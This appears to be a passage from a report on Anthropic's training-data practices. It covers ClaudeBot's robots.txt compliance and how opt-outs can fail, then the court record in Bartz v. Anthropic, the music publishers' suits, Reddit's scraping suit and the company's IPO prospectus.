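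Anthropic says an address on the list indicates one of its crawlers. It does not say the list is complete, so an unlisted address suggests an impostor but does not prove it.

For visits from listed addresses, the owner can then check three things:

- whether the robot has fetched `/robots.txt` since the last change;
- whether it has requested any closed page after that;
- whether the gaps between requests are at least as long as the Crawl-delay.

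The robots.txt standard lets crawlers use a stored copy of the file for up to a day, so requests in the first 24 hours after a change may not be violations. With a ten-second delay, the log should contain at most about six requests a minute. A crawler may use several addresses at once, so owners of large sites should count requests from all of Anthropic's addresses together.

If the log shows a problem, the owner can email the address on Anthropic's help page. Anthropic asks people to write from an email address that includes the site's domain, presumably to show a connection to it. Attaching the relevant log entries and a dated copy of robots.txt would help. Anthropic doesn't say how soon it will reply.

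### How a block can fail

A robots.txt file that blocks only the outdated names `anthropic-ai` and `Claude-Web` does not block ClaudeBot. Many files list these names, but Liu and colleagues found no documentation for either, and neither is among the three robots that Anthropic lists now.

Blocking Anthropic's IP addresses can also backfire because it stops ClaudeBot from reading robots.txt. Under the robots.txt standard, a crawler that receives a "forbidden" error for the file may treat the site as having no rules. If Anthropic later crawls from a new address, it may not know that the owner objected. Anthropic warns that such blocks may not "persistently guarantee an opt-out". An owner who also wants a firewall can let requests for `/robots.txt` through.

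Services that sit between a site and its visitors, such as Cloudflare, can block crawlers outright. This protects a site better than robots.txt does, though Liu and colleagues found that the services' lists of AI crawlers were incomplete. Fox warns that Cloudflare's "Block" option for AI training also stops Google's, Apple's and Microsoft's crawlers from indexing the site for search. Its "Disallow AI Training" option does not affect search indexing.

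A correct block may come too late for pages ClaudeBot has already collected. Anthropic applies the opt-out to a site's "future materials" and does not promise to remove earlier ones. It doesn't explain whether that phrase covers an old article that ClaudeBot has never fetched, but the block should keep ClaudeBot from fetching the article either way.

If an owner blocks ClaudeBot but not CCBot, Common Crawl can still copy the site, and Anthropic can get the pages from Common Crawl. Publishers seem to know this. IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals* reports that 41.3% of the sites the news-technology body crawled block CCBot, compared with about 38% for GPTBot. Blocking CCBot now does not remove copies already in Common Crawl's archives.

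A website's text may also reach Anthropic's training data through Claude-User. Text that an assistant fetches for a user can end up in the saved conversation, and Liu and colleagues point out that it could then enter the training data if the company trains on its chat logs. Anthropic trains on chats when users permit it, but does not discuss this possibility on its crawler page. An owner who wants to rule it out would have to block Claude-User too, and the site would then disappear from some answers.

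### What independent tests have found

Liu and colleagues watched their own test sites between September 2024 and March 2025 to see which AI crawlers obeyed robots.txt. They studied 24 user agents but could judge the behaviour of only eight, because the others did not visit or were not real crawlers. Seven of the eight obeyed, including CCBot and, as Anthropic promises, ClaudeBot. The exception was Bytespider, the crawler of TikTok's owner, ByteDance.

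In a larger Duke University study, *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion about crawlers in general. They analysed about 3.9 million requests to 36 university websites in February and March 2025. On one busy site, they used three increasingly strict versions of robots.txt for two weeks each. On sites where robots.txt stayed the same, they recorded how often bots read it.

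The 130 bots that identified themselves complied less with robots.txt as its rules became stricter. Crawlers for search-marketing tools complied most, and search engines' crawlers were among the least compliant. AI data scrapers, the category that includes ClaudeBot, were in between. Crawlers for AI search rarely checked the file.

These averages are weak evidence about ClaudeBot, which made only 684 recorded visits across all 36 sites, or 0.09% of the total, compared with 1,225 by GPTBot and 118,258 by Apple's Applebot. The result for AI data scrapers also combines companies whose crawlers behave very differently, as Bytespider's results in the other test suggest. The test by Liu and colleagues is better evidence of whether ClaudeBot obeys a block, although it covered only a few sites.

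Both studies identified crawlers mainly by their self-reported names. Kim and colleagues traced some apparent violations to spoofing, in which another program uses the name of a compliant bot. Testing named bots can also miss violations, because a company could crawl under a generic browser name. Neither study offers evidence that Anthropic does this.

Both studies also predate the October 2026 signal, and compliance with it will be harder to check. A website owner can see from server logs whether ClaudeBot fetched a closed page. But if the owner has refused only training, ClaudeBot is still allowed to fetch the page, and the logs don't show whether Anthropic later left it out of its training data.

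## How the disclosures compare with the court record

Anthropic chooses what to put in its published descriptions of training data, but it has less choice in a lawsuit, because US procedure lets each side demand the other's documents and question its staff under oath. Court documents differ in weight as evidence. A complaint contains only the plaintiff's allegations. A company's brief is good evidence of what it admits, and a judge's ruling decides a point unless a higher court reverses it.

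### Where Anthropic got its books

The fullest public account of Anthropic's sources comes from *Bartz v. Anthropic*. The writers Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued in August 2024, accusing Anthropic of pirating their books and copying them to train its models. Judge William Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on fair use before trial, in his *Order on Fair Use* of June 23, 2025.

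Because Anthropic had asked for this early ruling, Alsup had to give the authors the benefit of the doubt on disputed facts. For example, he assumed, but did not find, that the models had memorised the books almost word for word, as the authors claimed. His account of how Anthropic acquired the books is firmer because it draws heavily on what the company's executives and staff wrote or said.

| Source | When Anthropic acquired it | Copies |
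|---|---|---|
| Books3, a pirated collection | January or February 2021 | 196,640 |
| Library Genesis (LibGen), a pirate library | June 2021 | At least 5 million |
| Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi), a pirate library | July 2022 | At least 2 million |
| Printed books, bought in bulk | From 2024 | Millions |

Ben Mann, one of Anthropic's founders, downloaded the first two collections knowing they were pirated. Anthropic could have bought books instead, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to avoid what he called a "legal/practice/business slog". The company later became less keen on training on pirated books "for legal reasons", but it kept them.

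In February 2024 Anthropic hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to obtain "all the books in the world". Turvey asked major publishers about licences but let the conversations lapse. His team then bought printed books, many of them second-hand, from distributors and retailers. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away.

Anthropic put the pirated and the scanned books into one central library, which it planned to keep forever. Engineers chose different parts of it to train different models. They used portions of all three pirated collections and a fraction of the scanned books, so a book could be in the library without being used for training.

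### The three rulings on fair use

Fair use is the US doctrine that allows some copying without the copyright owner's permission. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market. A "transformative" use, which serves a new purpose instead of replacing the original, is more likely to qualify. Alsup ruled separately on training, on scanning and on the pirated library.

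Alsup held that training on the authors' books was fair use. The models learned statistical relationships between fragments of text in order to write something new, and he compared this to people who read books and later write their own. Copying whole books normally counts against fair use, but he gave more weight to how much of a work reaches the public, and the authors did not allege that Claude had given any user an infringing copy. They argued that Anthropic could have trained without their books. Alsup accepted that, but said the copying only had to be reasonably necessary. Because a model needs so much text, he found that using any one book was about as reasonable as using another.

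Alsup also ruled that buying and scanning printed books was fair use, but for a narrower reason. He held that Anthropic had merely replaced each paper copy it owned with a digital one that took up less space and was easier to search. The number of copies stayed the same, and there was no evidence that any scan had left the company. He did not accept Anthropic's argument that the scanning was part of training.

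Anthropic lost on the pirated library. It argued that later training justified the downloads, but Alsup treated the library as a separate use because Anthropic kept pirated books even after deciding never to train on them. The downloads replaced copies Anthropic could have bought, and he thought buying the same titles later could not undo the harm. He also doubted that a company could excuse piracy by training on the copies immediately and then deleting them, though he did not have to decide that.

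Debevoise's *Using Copyrighted Works as Training Data Was Fair Use* (2025) reports that two days later another judge in the same court, Judge Chhabria, differed and found Meta's training to be fair use even though Meta had taken books from pirate sites. Chhabria stressed that the result depended on the evidence in that case. Anthropic then asked for an early appeal on whether judges should look to a company's "ultimate purpose", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Asks for Early Appeal of AI Training Fair Use Ruling* (2025). The company warned that a class trial could expose it to "hundreds of billions of dollars in potential liability", as quoted in MediaPost's *Anthropic Presses For Fast Appeal In Copyright Fight*.

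Anthropic settled before a trial could decide whether it was liable for the pirated copies, and before a higher court had reviewed Alsup's reasoning. Other judges are free to disagree with him. The Third Circuit, an appeals court in another part of the country, has since ruled against a defunct legal research startup that had trained an AI tool on a competitor's material. The court said this was not a generative AI case, as Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* notes, so the ruling does not settle the question for models like Claude.

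### The settlement with authors

Banner Witcoff's *Biggest Public Copyright Settlement in History* lists three main terms of the settlement. Anthropic pays at least $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per work. It destroys the copies it took from pirate libraries such as LibGen and PiLiMi. In return, it gets a release that covers only past training, so it needs a lawful copy of any of the books before training on it again. None of these terms requires Anthropic to withdraw or retrain a model.

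The payment implies about 500,000 works, far fewer than the seven million pirated copies. Duplicates explain part of the difference. For instance, the library held five pirated copies of Bartz's novel *The Herd*.

The court gave the settlement final approval on July 20, 2026, according to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement Website. TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* (2026) reports that Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín rejected objections that the payout was too small and the lawyers' fees too high. Two law firms have appealed to the Ninth Circuit because the court excluded them from the fees, according to Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ*.

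The administrators scheduled the first payments, of about $2,203 per book, for the week of November 23. Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026) puts this at roughly 70% of each award, which would make a full award a little under $3,150. Anthropic's stock market listing in November made the remaining $450 million due within 30 days. If several people hold rights in one book, they have to divide the award.

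The settlement website also has a search tool for the list of works. Authors can't search Anthropic's own disclosures by title, so for many of them this tool is the most direct evidence available. A match means that the settlement covers the book because of a pirated copy, but it doesn't show that any model was trained on the book. A book missing from the list may still be among the millions that Anthropic bought and scanned.

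Another group of authors, including the journalist John Carreyrou, is still suing Anthropic. They sued it together with five other companies, and a judge has told them to pursue each company separately, according to Law360's *Anthropic, Other Tech Giants Get Authors' Copyright Suit Split*.

### Would the disclosures have told an author about the books?

Anthropic's promises about its crawler had no bearing on *Bartz*, because the books came from pirate libraries and second-hand print copies, not through ClaudeBot. Authors could not use robots.txt to block copying from either source. Alsup mentioned that Anthropic may have copied passages from the authors' books along with reviews, academic papers and blog posts. A crawler could have collected those, but neither side made an issue of them.

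The general descriptions of sources would not have helped much either. The phrase "publicly available" in the older model reports could cover a pirate library like LibGen without being literally false, because anyone can download from it, but most readers would take the phrase to mean ordinary websites.

"Non-public data from third parties" fits the books even less well. The pirated collections were open to anyone, and the printed books had been on sale in shops. A reader might stretch the phrase to cover the scans, which contractors made and Anthropic kept private, but would more naturally think of licensed databases. The wording in the 2026 EU summary, "acquired physical texts", is an improvement because an author can at least learn from it that Anthropic used print. But only the court record shows that Anthropic bought millions of books, often second-hand, and destroyed them after scanning.

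A more precise list of training data would still have missed some of the conduct that Alsup declined to excuse as fair use. The model reports describe the data used to train a model, but the pirated library also held books that Anthropic never used for training. Neither the Hub nor the EU form has a place to list those books.

The court record is also incomplete. Anthropic trained on parts of the pirated collections, but Alsup did not match those parts to particular released versions of Claude. When the authors asked which library copies Anthropic had copied again, the company said the request was too broad where it covered models that were not commercially released, and that it could not count all its copying even for those that were. It had earlier handed over a spreadsheet showing what was in several training mixes, but took it back in April 2025.

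Anthropic had told Stanford CRFM that details of this kind were proprietary. But in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic had to prove that its copying was fair use, and the court counted the missing information against it.

### The music publishers' suits

Music publishers including Universal, Concord and ABKCO have sued Anthropic twice. Their first suit dates from October 2023 and covers around 500 works, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO*. Unlike the plaintiffs in *Bartz*, the publishers complain about Claude's answers as well as its training. Alsup had written that the authors' case would have been different if Claude's answers had been infringing.

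PayAuthors, a website that tracks AI copyright suits, has summarised the main filings. In March 2026 the publishers asked Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic had infringed the lyrics to 499 songs, both in training and in Claude's output, and that neither was fair use. PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026) lists this claim as an allegation. In its own motion in April, Anthropic acknowledged that it had trained Claude on the lyrics, along with a vast amount of other copyrighted material, but argued that this was fair use and that users were responsible for any lyrics in the output (PayAuthors, *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers*, 2026).

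Anthropic had said that it had no particular need for the lyrics, and in August the publishers cited this as a reason to reject its fair-use defence, as PayAuthors' *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics* (2026) recounts. The plaintiffs in *Bartz* had made much the same argument about their books and lost. Anthropic's reply in September resembled the reasoning that had won in that case. According to PayAuthors' *Anthropic replies that it needed essentially all public web text* (2026), Anthropic argued that a general-purpose model required essentially all publicly available text, and that the lyrics were a by-product of collecting it.

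A songwriter can learn more from these filings than from the disclosures. The model reports refer to public information on the internet, which could include lyrics, but Anthropic acknowledges in its brief that it trained on them. The phrase "essentially all" also gives a better idea of the scale than a box for more than ten trillion tokens.

Taken literally, the phrase would include pages whose owners had blocked ClaudeBot. But it is weak evidence that Anthropic broke its robots.txt promise, because the company was arguing about how much text a model needs, and PayAuthors was paraphrasing that argument. Proving a breach would require server logs or Anthropic's own crawling records.

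At a hearing in early October 2026, Judge Lee appeared open to the fair-use defence and suggested that "mash-up" lyrics might qualify, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. But later that month she called Anthropic's arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the kinds of output in dispute (Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*). The motions still appeared to be pending in December.

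The second suit, from 2026, is closer to *Bartz* because the publishers allege that Anthropic took songs from pirate sites. Law360's *Music Publishers Fight To Keep $3B Anthropic IP Case Alive* describes the material as sheet music and songbooks and puts the claim at $3 billion. The suit covers more than 20,000 songs and also names Amodei as a defendant.

Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* reports that a judge dismissed these claims in early November but allowed the publishers to amend their complaint. The dismissal does not establish where the songs came from, because a judge ruling on a motion to dismiss considers whether the allegations would support a legal claim if they were true. The account of pirated songbooks is still an allegation, while a court ruling supports the account of pirated books in *Bartz*.

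### Reddit's complaint about the crawler

Reddit's 2025 suit bears most directly on ClaudeBot. Reddit alleges that Anthropic's bots visited its site 100,000 times after Anthropic said it had stopped crawling it. Anthropic disputes the claims, and no court has yet decided whether the visits took place as Reddit describes.

Reddit relies on contract and related state law more than on copyright, likely partly because its users generally keep the copyright in the posts they write. This makes it hard for Reddit to sue over the copying itself. It can more easily argue that Anthropic broke the site's user agreement by collecting the posts for commercial use.

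The choice of law also affects which court hears the case. Federal courts have exclusive power over copyright claims, while a dispute about a website's terms usually belongs in state court. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*, describes how Anthropic tried to avoid state court but Judge Trina Thompson sent all five claims back there. The case was active in state court in the autumn of 2026. Rijo reports that Thompson found Anthropic bound by Reddit's user agreement. Her order was about where the case belongs, so the state court still has to decide whether Anthropic broke the agreement and owes Reddit anything.

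If Reddit wins, a ban in a site's terms of use could be legally enforceable even if it doesn't block crawlers. Website owners would then have a possible remedy besides robots.txt, though an expensive one. iFixit's terms had such a ban, and it did not keep ClaudeBot away.

The source of the visits matters more than their number, because even a few by ClaudeBot would contradict a statement that crawling had stopped. Visits by Claude-User or an impostor would not show that Anthropic was still collecting training data, so the state court may have to determine which bot made the visits.

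### What Anthropic tells investors

Anthropic described its legal position again in its *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus it filed with the US securities regulator on October 26, 2026, as it prepared to sell shares to the public. The prospectus is worth reading beside the Transparency Hub because investors can sue over misleading statements in it, which gives the company a reason to admit to risks.

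*Anthropic's IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026), from a newsletter on AI copyright, reproduces part of the S-1's passage on copyright. Anthropic says that it believes in good faith that its practices are fair use, but that the application of copyright law to model training "has not been authoritatively resolved". This is more cautious than its victory on training in *Bartz* might suggest, but it is accurate, because that ruling came from a single trial judge and the settlement ended the case.

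The same passage extends the uncertainty to open-source licences, the terms on which programmers let others reuse their code. The model reports do not mention these licences. The EU summary for Opus 5 mentions open-source software, but only the prospectus discloses that Anthropic regards the licences as a legal risk.
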